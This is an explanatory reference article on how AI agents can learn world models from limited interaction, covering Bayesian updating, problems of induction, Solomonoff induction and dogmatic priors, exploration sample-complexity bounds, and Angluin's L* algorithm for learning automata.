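# How an AI agent can derive its world model from limited interaction instead of inheriting it from training data

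## What does it mean to derive a world model instead of inheriting it?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on a system and observes what happens. To choose its actions well, it needs to predict their effects, and whatever in the agent makes these predictions is its world model. Developers usually supply much of this model in advance by training the agent on records from other people and programs, such as web text, videos and logs of past sessions. The agent therefore starts with expectations about doors, kitchens and file systems that it has never tested. An agent can also derive the rules itself by trying actions and keeping track of the results.

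Agents built on large language models, neural networks trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next, can partly inherit a world model from that text and partly derive one from interaction. In familiar surroundings, the expectations they learned from text save a great deal of trial and error. In a game with invented rules or a company's in-house software, those expectations may be wrong, and then it matters how quickly the agent can replace them using a handful of observations.

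### Environments and transition functions

The terms below come from reinforcement learning and control theory. The *environment* is the system the agent acts on and observes, with rules the agent may not know. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In a simple text game, opening an unlocked drawer leads to an open drawer with probability 1. When a robot grips a wet glass, several outcomes are possible, each with probability below 1.

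The agent seldom sees the whole state. It receives an *observation*, which may omit much of the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change a computer's state without producing any informative output. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) therefore lets the agent's choices depend on its interaction history, meaning every observation and action so far. Zhu adds that the history is useful even to an agent that sees the full state but does not know the environment, because past transitions help to identify the rules.

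Here, "state" means the condition of the environment itself. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for whatever information the agent has about its environment at a given step, ideally a summary that keeps everything essential from the past. What counts as the environment depends on the agent's interface. Lecture notes from Stanford University define it partly by the sets of actions and observations available to the agent, so adding a sensor gives the agent a new environment even if its physical surroundings stay the same.

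A *world model*, then, is an estimate of the transition function. Where the agent cannot see states, it is an estimate of the next observation given the history and the action. The estimate need not take the form of a table or a simulator. It does differ from a *policy*, which selects actions: in the terms of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy maps states to actions, and a world model maps states and actions to subsequent states. (The same paper cites a 2025 proof that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model.)

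Not everyone uses the term this way, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that results based on different definitions may not be comparable. The idea is older than the field. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to model a game environment, then trained a much smaller controller to act with its help. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that leaves out the effects of actions. The test is whether a simple function can read some feature of the world from a network's internal activity, and whether an equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. A lookup table that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe contains no world model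 by that standard, but it does by the definition used here, which concerns what an agent predicts and on what grounds, whatever the mechanism.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning

*Pretraining* adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit a large body of existing records. A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The text is full of actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that a network can pick up implicit knowledge of both. But Zhu cautions that a model that can continue a text plausibly may still fail on unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction. Zhu also warns that a model that learns from recordings without knowing which actions produced them averages over whatever the people in the recordings happened to do, so it is a poor guide to what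 would follow from doing something else.

*Reinforcement learning* improves an agent's behaviour by trial and error, using a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Some methods also learn an explicit world model and plan with it, while others learn directly which actions tend to lead to more reward.

*In-context learning* happens after training, when a language model's predictions change in response to examples or a log of its earlier moves while its weights stay the same. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes a line of work that treats this as Bayesian inference. On this view, the text in the context shifts probability from one hypothesis about its origin to another, and the shift takes place in the network's activations.

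### Whose experience, and where it sits

The *source* of an agent's belief is separate from its *storage*. A belief can be based on other people's records or on the agent's own actions, and it can be stored in the weights, in the context or in memory files that the agent can reread later. Saying that an agent inherits what is in its weights and derives what is in its context confuses source with storage.

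| Agent | Source | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| An agent trained only by playing an arcade game | Its own actions | Weights |
| A frozen language model predicting what happens in a kitchen | Other people's records | Weights |
| A language model exploring an unknown game | Other people's records at the start, its own actions as it plays | Weights at the start, then also context and memory files |

The arcade agent resembles one in the notes from Stanford University, which should get better over many trials without knowing the particular game in advance. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights and came from play. The kitchen model also answers from its weights, but it learned what happens to a dropped glass from training data, without ever having dropped one.

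Knowledge in an agent's context, too, can be either inherited or derived from its own interaction. A manual pasted into a prompt rests on somebody else's experience. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), by contrast, a frozen language model predicts how proposed research experiments will turn out. The system runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds the real outcomes to the records in the model's context. The predictions improve through the system's own trials, without any change to the world model's weights.

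*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that work in text. Its examples show that the same training procedure can use data from very different sources. WebWorld gathered 1.06 million trajectories from the real web. Simia produced over 90,000 transitions without access to any real environment, by starting from a handful of seed trajectories and having a language model play the user, the agent and the environment. A network trained on Simia's output learns from something that looks like experience, but nearly all the content must come from the simulating model's own training text.

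An *inherited belief* is one that comes from training data the agent did not gather by acting. A *derived belief* is one that the agent's own observations support and could have overturned. The last condition matters because an agent may hold a correct belief and see nothing that contradicts it, even though the belief came entirely from training. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposed rules for an environment that the agent could only partly observe, and the method then refined those rules against recorded behaviour. Eight of ten runs recovered certain conventions exactly, although the description given to the model had not stated them. The paper does not count this as learning from data, because the language model may already have been biased towards those conventions.

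### A difference of degree

Most beliefs of a working agent owe something to training and something to observation. Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much. Take two rival hypotheses about an environment. The *prior* odds are the odds the agent gives to one against the other before some evidence, and the *posterior* odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Then:

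log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of log likelihood ratios

The prior contains what the agent brought with it, and each observation adds a term. Alan Turing used this additive form during the Second World War, measuring evidence in units he named decibans (Good, 1979, *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*).

Suppose an agent's training has left it with odds of 99 to 1 that a certain kind of door opens only with a key, rather than with a push. A push works 90% of the time under the push rule and 10% of the time under the key rule, because somebody has already unlocked the door. Each opening without a key is 9 times as likely under the push rule. After two such openings, the odds for the push rule are 81 to 99, or about 45%. After three, they are 729 to 99, or about 88%.

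Now give the same evidence to an agent whose inherited odds for the key rule are 999,999 to 1.

| Openings without a key | Probability of the rival rule, from 99 to 1 | Probability of the rival rule, from 999,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.07% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 35% |
| 7 | over 99.99% | 83% |

It takes seven openings before this agent favours the rival. The two agents follow the same rule and see the same door, and they differ only in how much evidence it takes to outweigh what they started with. If an agent gives the rival a prior of exactly zero, its log odds are minus infinity and no number of openings will move them. (The formula also needs some prior to start from.)

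Evidence can be strong and still leave a hypothesis improbable. In a medical example from MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, an eye abnormality is ten times more likely in people with Marfan syndrome, which has a prior probability of 1 in 15,000. A patient with the abnormality still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the disease. The agent's observations can also count against the rival hypothesis, so they can overturn a belief in it. If the agent pushes and the door stays shut, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 9, which cancels the evidence from exactly one opening.

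Adding the terms assumes that the observations are independent given whichever hypothesis is true, a condition that slides from MIT (2017) include for repeated updating. Observations of the door could easily violate it. If a caretaker left the lock open all afternoon, the agent learns almost nothing from the second push that it didn't learn from the first, and seven openings before dinner may provide little more evidence than one.

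Researchers who model language models in these terms tend to include a discount like this. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives each hypothesis about the structure behind a text a starting log odds b, which is negative if the model initially treats the hypothesis as unlikely, and lets evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of observations. The log odds reach zero after (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) observations, where γ scales the evidence and α sets how fast its growth slows. With α at zero, this gives the same figures as the door example, 2.1 observations for the first agent and 6.3 for the second. With α at 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the figures rise to about 4 and 40, so a strong inherited belief takes many more observations to correct when those observations overlap.

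How much the data adds varies a lot between environments. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, an agent using a world model from a single request to the language model won 8% of episodes in an environment called Lava. The full procedure, which refines the world model against data, raised that to 83%. In another environment, Block, the agent already won 49% of episodes with the first proposed world model, and the full procedure raised that only to 60%.

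### Calibrated derivation

*Calibrated derivation*, a term specific to this reference, means forming a world model whose confidence is no greater than the stated prior and the agent's observations warrant. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the key rule over the rival rule, and two openings lower the key rule's probability to 55%. The agent meets the standard if it now gives the rival rule 45%. It fails if it presents the rival rule as established or still gives the key rule 99%.

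The standard includes the word "stated" because it is relative to a prior. After three openings, one agent in the table gives the rival 88% and the other gives it 0.07%, and each figure is justified given that agent's prior. The standard doesn't test whether either prior was itself justified, or whether the agents are calibrated in the technical sense, meaning that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases.

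Coin flips are the simplest test of whether language models come near this standard, because the right answer is known at every step. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often begin with a biased prior but then update in a broadly Bayesian way, and attributed the remaining errors mainly to the priors. *BayesBench* (2026) is less reassuring. It compares models with a Bayesian reference that starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, so after t flips with n heads, the reference probability of heads is (1 + n)/(2 + t), or 67% after three heads in four flips. Over 100 flips, the models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently moved towards 0% or 100% while the reference was still far from either. If the larger models are overshooting,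 better priors alone will probably not fix the problem.

One remedy is to ask the language model only for the likelihoods and do the arithmetic outside it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tries this. Asking a model directly for a log likelihood ratio gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign. Asking how typical the observation would look under each hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then computing the ratio worked better. The formula still depends on judgement, because someone or something has to estimate how probable an observation is under each hypothesis, and a language model's estimate will draw on its training.

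### What "limited" counts

Interaction is limited when an agent has a small *interaction budget*, which is the number of actions, resets or queries it may use for learning. A reset returns the environment to a starting condition. For example, an agent that pushes a door seven times and has it locked again between pushes has used seven actions and six resets.

Computation does not count toward an agent's interaction budget, whether the agent thinks for an hour about three openings or runs thousands of imagined episodes inside its own world model. This computation may well be useful, since it can turn up a hypothesis the agent had overlooked or improve its estimate of a likelihood, but it adds no new observations.

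Counting this way makes sense because real interaction is often scarce. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) notes that robots wear out, that a web agent may delete or send something that nobody can take back, and that online services are hard to copy for running a thousand trials at once. By comparison, one study in the survey by Li and colleagues collected between 40,000 and 70,000 trajectories for each of five text environments, which is feasible only where trials are easy to run. Resets should be counted separately because they may not exist outside a simulator. Zhu observes that many real situations never return to the same initial conditions. An agent that cannot get the door locked again may get only one informative push.

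## Can an agent start without assumptions?

An agent must start with some assumptions. Bayes' rule requires a prior, and unless that prior favours some hypotheses over others, the agent's past observations give it no information about the next one. These assumptions can be quite small, but some do much more damage than others.

### Hume's problem of induction

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. He argued that even a perfectly rational Adam, on his first day, could not have told from looking at water that it would suffocate him. We learn what causes what only from experience, which covers only the cases we have already met. Concluding that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because last week's was therefore requires a further inference.

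Hume considered two kinds of argument for expecting the future to be like the past, and rejected both. A demonstrative argument, like those in geometry, would have to show that the alternative is contradictory, but anyone can conceive of trees that flourish in December or snow that tastes of salt. A probable argument, which reasons from what has happened before, would already assume that the future will be like the past. So an agent cannot justify relying on experience by observing that experience has been reliable so far.

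Hume asked what supports our inferences from experience, without advising anyone to stop making them. He noticed that a hundred trials with the same result persuade people far more than one does, and he could find no reasoning that explains the difference. A Bayesian can answer that each trial adds its own log likelihood ratio, but this helps predict the next trial only if the prior already links past trials to future ones.

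### Goodman's new riddle

Hume's own explanation was that regular experience forms habits of expectation. The twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that only some regularities form such habits. For example, every word an audience has heard partway through a lecture came before the lecture's final sentence, but nobody expects this to be true of every word still to come.

Goodman's best-known example uses an invented word. In the version in the lecture notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, an object is "grue" if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same evidence, yet they disagree about the next emerald. (No emerald has to change colour. If the second hypothesis is true, the ones still in the ground have been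 blue all along.)

An agent that experiments with a button has the same problem. Suppose it has pressed the button 99 times, and each press has toggled a lamp. "The button toggles the lamp" fits all 99 steps. So does "the button toggles the lamp until step 100", which implies that the next press will do nothing. Both rules give probability 1 to everything the agent has seen, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them have not changed.

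Goodman argued that whether a rule mentions an arbitrary step depends on the vocabulary, so the second rule can't be dismissed just because it mentions one. Suppose a language has the word "togs", which means "toggles before step 100 and does nothing afterwards", and the word "nogs", which means "does nothing before step 100 and toggles afterwards". Its speakers can state the second rule as "the button togs the lamp". To describe ordinary toggling, they have to say that the button togs the lamp until step 100 and nogs it from then on.

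A prior can decide between these rules. Suppose the agent gives half its probability to permanent toggling and divides the other half among the rules "until step n", with a share of 1/(n(n + 1)) for each n. (The shares cannot be equal, because infinitely many equal shares would not add up to a finite total.) The 99 presses eliminate every n up to 99, which raises the probability of permanent toggling from 50% to 99%. But the odds of permanent toggling against "until step 100" were 10,100 to 1 before the first press and have not changed. An agent with a different prior could see the same 99 presses and expect the next one to fail.

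### The no-free-lunch theorem

If the number of possibilities is finite, an agent can give them all equal weight, and then it learns nothing. David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in 1996. Take a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels, and let f be any function from inputs to labels. A learning algorithm sees m correctly labelled examples, chosen in a way that does not depend on f, and its error C is the fraction of mistakes it makes on inputs outside those examples. Then for any two algorithms A and B:

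Σ_f E(C | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(C | f, m, B)

All algorithms have the same expected error when it is averaged over every possible function f with equal weight. With two labels, that error is 1/2, even for an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of what its examples suggest.

In the lamp example, three further presses have eight possible sequences of results. Whatever an agent predicts, one sequence matches all three predictions, three match two, three match one, and one matches none. If every sequence gets equal weight, the agent averages 1.5 correct predictions. The 99 earlier presses make no difference, because equal weighting treats each press as a separate flip of a fair coin.

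The usual reply is that real environments are not drawn uniformly from all possible sequences. A uniform average puts nearly all its weight on sequences with no pattern. Fewer than 1 in 500 sequences of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. Lamps, doors and file systems are much more regular. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) observes that a predictor without knowledge of a domain has to rely on properties that data from many real domains share.

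This reply explains why learning algorithms work in practice, but only by adding an assumption about the world. The evidence for that assumption is that environments have been regular so far, which leads back to Hume's problem of induction. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) takes the basic lesson to be that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. He adds that free lunches may exist for a sufficiently weak form of success.

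### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that leaves out no computable pattern. It works as follows.

1. Choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program.
2. Give each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit.
3. To find the probability M(x) of an observed sequence x, add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x.
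4. Predict the next symbol b with probability M(xb)/M(x), where xb is the sequence x followed by b.

Each observation eliminates the programs that would have printed something else, and the shortest programs left have most of the weight. On an ordinary machine, "toggle until step 100" needs a longer program than "toggle" because it has to store the number 100 and test for it. If that takes 13 extra bits, the odds are 2^13, or 8,192 to 1, in favour of permanent toggling.

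One can also write M, up to a constant factor, as a weighted average over computable environments. Each environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), its *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program for it. The average is at least as large as any single term in it, so if μ is the true environment:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The quantity −log₂ M(x) is the predictor's total loss over the whole sequence, where the loss at each step is −log₂ p and p is the probability it gave to what then happened. So the predictor never loses more than K(μ) bits beyond what it would have lost by knowing the true environment from the start. In a deterministic environment, μ(x) is 1, and every wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss because the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2. A rule with a 200-bit program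 therefore allows at most 200 wrong guesses, even over a million steps. For a random source with a program of length s, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) similarly shows that the predictions are accurate on most steps once the number of observations far exceeds s/ε², where ε is the tolerated error.

(These bounds suppose that the true environment is among the hypotheses; *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) treats data that only partly follow a computable rule.)

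No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's does, must therefore be incomputable. Programmers can approximate it with more and more computing time, but they cannot tell how close the approximation is, and a longer run may give a worse answer than a shorter one. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) considers a smaller class of forecasters, roughly the programs whose loops have a length fixed in advance. Leshem's predictor is computable,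 and its long-run average error is no worse than that of any forecaster in the class.

The choice of machine also raises Goodman's problem about vocabulary again. On a machine with "togs" as a basic instruction, the rule that fails at step 100 has the shorter program. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translating program, so changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg points out that, for a given sequence, a suitable choice of machine can make the difference arbitrarily large. He concludes that advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

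*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends universal induction as an ideal by arguing that a designer is unlikely to build a predictor that does much better than a universal mixture given everything the designer knows. Such a predictor would have to contain extra information about the data, which the paper argues no design process available to the designer is likely to supply. The argument assumes that human design is itself a kind of algorithm. It also compares predictors with a mixture that already has the designer's knowledge, so it does not show how to start from nothing.

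### A prior that no evidence corrects

A pure predictor receives the same observations whatever it predicts, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. But an agent's actions affect what it observes, so its choice of prior can have a permanent effect.

The standard theoretical example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent that holds a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to choose a universal prior, called a *dogmatic prior*, that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however poor.

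Suppose an agent's policy is never to press a button, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.02 from this policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ until the agent presses the button, then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter's prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so if ε is 0.01, ν starts with a probability of about 99%. The prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment a positive probability.

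While the agent leaves the button alone, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and ν stays at 99%. The expected reward of pressing is at most about 0.0099, because only ξ allows any reward afterwards. That is less than 0.02, so the agent never presses, even if a press would earn the full reward of 1 at every later step. The agent at the locked door also started at odds of 99 to 1, but three openings were enough to change its belief. This agent gets no such evidence because it never presses the button.

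The prior that does this need not differ much from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.01. A predictor using the dogmatic machine would make at most about seven more errors, but an acting agent could stay stuck permanently. In one of their examples, a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. In others, the agent keeps playing the same slot machine or moving in a loop, as long as it expects some reward there. The problem affects Bayesian agents generally, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

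The agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn still converges to the truth, so it ends up well calibrated about the part of the environment it visits and wrong about the rest. Leike and Hutter also note exceptions. AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because threats to later rewards then don't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also do well when they can always get from any state to any other and give enough weight to the distant future.

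Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but a more ordinary prior can have the same effect. An agent that has learned from text that a certain command wipes the disk will not run it, and so will never find out that the local version is harmless. Avoiding the command is usually the right decision, which is why the obvious remedy, deliberate exploration, is risky. Adding exploration to AIXI can guarantee that its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. To get that guarantee, however, the agent has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it may enter a trap where even the best possible performance is poor.

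### Small built-in priors

A prior can be much narrower than Solomonoff's and still contain far less information than a library of web text. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that human infants begin with a few specialised systems, which she calls core knowledge. One represents objects as connected bodies that move along continuous paths and affect each other on contact. Others represent approximate number and agents that pursue goals.

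Assumptions like these can greatly reduce how much interaction an agent needs. If it treats a screen of 64 by 64 cells as unrelated dots, it has 4,096 things to predict at each step. If it assumes ten lasting objects, it has ten positions to predict, and what it learns about an object in one place still applies when the object moves. The same assumptions can also mislead it. An agent that expects objects to affect each other only on contact will be slow to suspect that a button controls a lamp across the room.

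Developers may not have to build such priors in by hand. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* describes V-JEPA, a Meta model that learned by predicting parts of videos. The researchers tested it as psychologists test infants, by comparing its surprise at possible and impossible events. After 128 hours of video, it did well on object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when they are out of sight. This is good evidence that a network can acquire some core knowledge by watching. It does not settle what infants start with, and it does not show that an agent can acquire this knowledge within a small interaction budget, because V-JEPA took no actions and learned from other people's recordings.

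### Learning from self-generated sequences

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* and removed the recordings. Two small networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a universal machine runs them. The learner practises predicting each byte of their output from the bytes before it.

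To encourage useful programs, the team rewarded the generator for programs whose output would move the learner's weights in the direction they had been moving over the latter half of training so far. Output that the learner has already mastered produces almost no movement, and noise produces movement in unrelated directions. The team had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can become arbitrarily hard to predict just by adding random bytes. A penalty keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's does.

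The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of web text, images, speech, melodies and DNA improved steadily as the team used more computation. Learners trained on programs drawn at random from a fixed short-program prior improved much more slowly. The team found no program that produced the Fibonacci sequence among 164 million of these random programs, while the generator had written one by round 512. A universal prior includes every useful program, but finding them takes a search. Training on sequences from artificial grammars, a more specialised source, gave better results on text and code but worse ones on images and sound, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch argument.

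The learner could also pick up new rules from examples in its context. On an addition task, it began by guessing common bytes and then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum right, and by eight examples it got the upper half right as well. Self-play also sped up later training on real data. The pretrained network converged after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. These figures exclude the computation spent on self-play, and the gap in final accuracy was small.

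In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Yoav Levine, who supervised the work at Tel Aviv University, said it disproved the assumption that a model needs enormous amounts of real-world data before it can learn anything useful. He also called it a proof of concept with small models. All of them had fewer than 25 million parameters. Natural data had a slight influence, because the team used prediction losses on web text and DNA to choose some training settings. The networks also started with assumptions that people built in when they chose the programming language, the network design and the reward.

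Cowsik and colleagues state the main limit explicitly: "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world." Self-play uses none of the interaction budget and could prepare an agent to recognise a rule after fewer presses of a button, but the agent must still interact with the world to learn what a particular button does.

### What "derived" can mean

Sterkenburg describes a common Bayesian view that inductive inference is justified only relative to a prior, and that nothing justifies the prior absolutely. If this view is right, an agent cannot derive beliefs without assumptions. A belief can still count as derived if the agent's observations support it and could have overturned it, but whether it meets this condition depends on which alternative it is compared with.

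After 99 presses, the agent has derived the belief that the button toggles the lamp, in the sense that its observations rule out a button that does nothing and one that works only until step 50. But the observations fit a button that works only until step 100 equally well, so until the next press, the agent has only its prior as a reason to reject that rule. Anyone who claims that an agent derived a rule should therefore be able to name the alternatives that its observations excluded.

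The possible observations must also be ones the agent might actually make. A single press of the button could refute the dogmatic agent's belief that pressing leads to zero reward forever. But the agent will never press it, and the observations it does make are irrelevant to what the button does, so it derives nothing about the button however long it runs.

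## How much interaction does it take, and which actions teach the most?

An agent needs many tries to learn how often an action succeeds. Suppose a robot's grip on a wet glass holds about half the time, and the agent wants to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of tries is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

With p at 0.5, this comes to about 385. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number.

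### Counting visits

Each such estimate covers one action in one state. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 of these pairs, so if each pair has one uncertain probability near one half, the agent needs 15,400 tries. With 100 states, it needs 154,000. About 1 in 20 of these estimates will still be off by more than 0.05. For 95% confidence that all 40 estimates in the smaller environment are within 0.05, the agent needs roughly 1,040 tries per pair.

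The agent usually needs more interaction than this, because it has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and an action may lead to any of S states instead of just two. The number of tries needed to estimate a distribution over S outcomes grows in proportion to S. There are S × A state-action pairs, so the total grows with S²A.

Work on *reward-free exploration* quantifies how much interaction an agent needs. The agent explores for a number of episodes without seeing rewards, and each episode begins with a reset and lasts H steps. It is then given a reward function worth at most 1 per step and must find, without further interaction, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the hardest environments with S states and A actions require on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, even if the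 same rules apply at every step. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a lower bound of order S²AH³/ε² for environments whose rules may differ from one step to the next. Existing algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

These expressions leave out constants, so they show how the number of episodes grows, not how many the agent will actually need. Doubling the number of states quadruples the number of episodes. If the agent knows beforehand that the reward will come from a fairly small set, the number of episodes falls to SAH³/ε², and doubling the states only doubles it. Roughly, the agent then needs to learn how much reward will follow each action, which takes less data than learning a full distribution over next states.

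Ridel and Cohen also describe an ideal exploration policy, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of visiting each state-action pair. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the policy cannot neglect any pair it can reach. An agent cannot calculate this policy without knowing the transition function, so their algorithm approximates the policy as it explores.

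### What structure saves

The bounds above apply when what the agent learns in one state tells it nothing about any other. Most environments are more regular than that. In a grid of 100 cells where the floor is equally slippery everywhere, the agent can pool its observations from all the cells and needs 385 tries for each of four actions, or 1,540 instead of 154,000. If it knows that the environment is deterministic, one try per state-action pair is enough. Pooling assumes that every cell behaves the same way, so if one contains a trapdoor, the pooled estimate will hide it.

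*Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) studies a more general structure, in which the transition function is a weighted sum of d known components and the agent has to learn only the weights. Its algorithm needs on the order of H⁵d/ε² episodes when d is at most H, and H⁴d²/ε² when d is larger. Neither expression includes the number of states, so adding states doesn't increase the number of episodes needed unless it also increases d.

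However, someone has to supply the components. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) considers a related case in which the agent must discover the relevant features of states and actions itself. The amount of interaction it needs must then grow at least in proportion to the number of actions, whereas an agent that already knows the features can avoid this dependence. Correct inherited knowledge of which features matter can therefore reduce the interaction needed, even if it includes none of the environment's particular rules.

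### Irreversible actions

If the agent can reach a state in only 1 episode out of 100, then 385 visits will take about 38,500 episodes. That is expensive but possible, because every episode begins with a reset. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm gives up on the states that are hardest to reach, which loses little, since a state that no policy visits often cannot contribute much to the expected reward. (This reasoning relies on the cap of 1 on the reward at each step. A rare state that does lasting damage would be a different matter.)

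If an agent can't reset its environment, some rules are impossible to learn, no matter how many actions it takes. Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, and each locks permanently behind whoever goes through it. An agent that takes the left door will never observe the right room, however long it studies the left one. It can predict what the right room is like by assuming that the two rooms are alike, but it can't check. Similarly, an agent can delete a file only once if the file has no backup.

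When actions can't be undone, a designer can partly compensate by giving the agent copies to experiment on, such as a box of cheap glasses or a duplicate of the file system. When resets are available, the agent still has to use them well, and the AutumnBench benchmark tests how people and language models use them.

### Learning a hidden automaton with L*

Choosing actions carefully can greatly reduce the interaction an agent needs. The classic demonstration is L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a word letter by letter and then accepts or rejects it. The words the automaton accepts make up its *language*. L* can use a *membership query* to check whether a particular word is in the language, or an *equivalence query* to check whether a complete automaton it proposes is right. If the proposal is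 wrong, L* receives a counterexample, a word on which the proposed and hidden automata give different results.

One example is the language of all words over a and b with an even number of a's. It describes a lamp that starts out lit, where a means pressing a toggle button and b means waiting. A word is in the language if the lamp is lit at the end. L* learns this language as follows.

1. Query the empty word, a and b. The answers are yes, no and yes.
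2. Compare the answers. The result after a differs from the result at the start, so a must lead to a second state. The result after b is the same as at the start, so treat b as leading back to the starting state for now.
3. Find out where each letter leads from the second state by querying aa and ab. The answers are yes and no.
4. Every letter now leads from every known state to a known state, so build the automaton and submit it as an equivalence query. It is correct.

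| Word | In the language? | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Start |
| a | No | Second |
| b | Yes | Start |
| aa | Yes | Start |
| ab | No | Second |

L* can learn a small automaton with five membership queries and one equivalence query. With a larger automaton, some of its proposals will be wrong, but it uses each counterexample to find at least one state it had missed, so it never needs more equivalence queries than there are states.

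Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) give the bounds on the total number of queries in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*. For n states, k letters and counterexamples of at most m letters, L* needs on the order of kn²m queries, and a later algorithm called TTT needs kn² + n log m. With nine states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 16 letters, these come to about 2,600 and 200 if we ignore constants. Querying every word of up to 16 letters, enough to tell any two nine-state automata apart, would take 131,071 queries.

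Learning an automaton from few queries depends heavily on the equivalence query, which real environments seldom offer. A combination lock, for example, can be modeled as an automaton that accepts a single seven-letter word over a two-letter alphabet. A learner restricted to membership queries might need 127 of them to find the combination, even if it knew the length. With an equivalence query, it could propose that the lock never opens and receive the combination as the counterexample.

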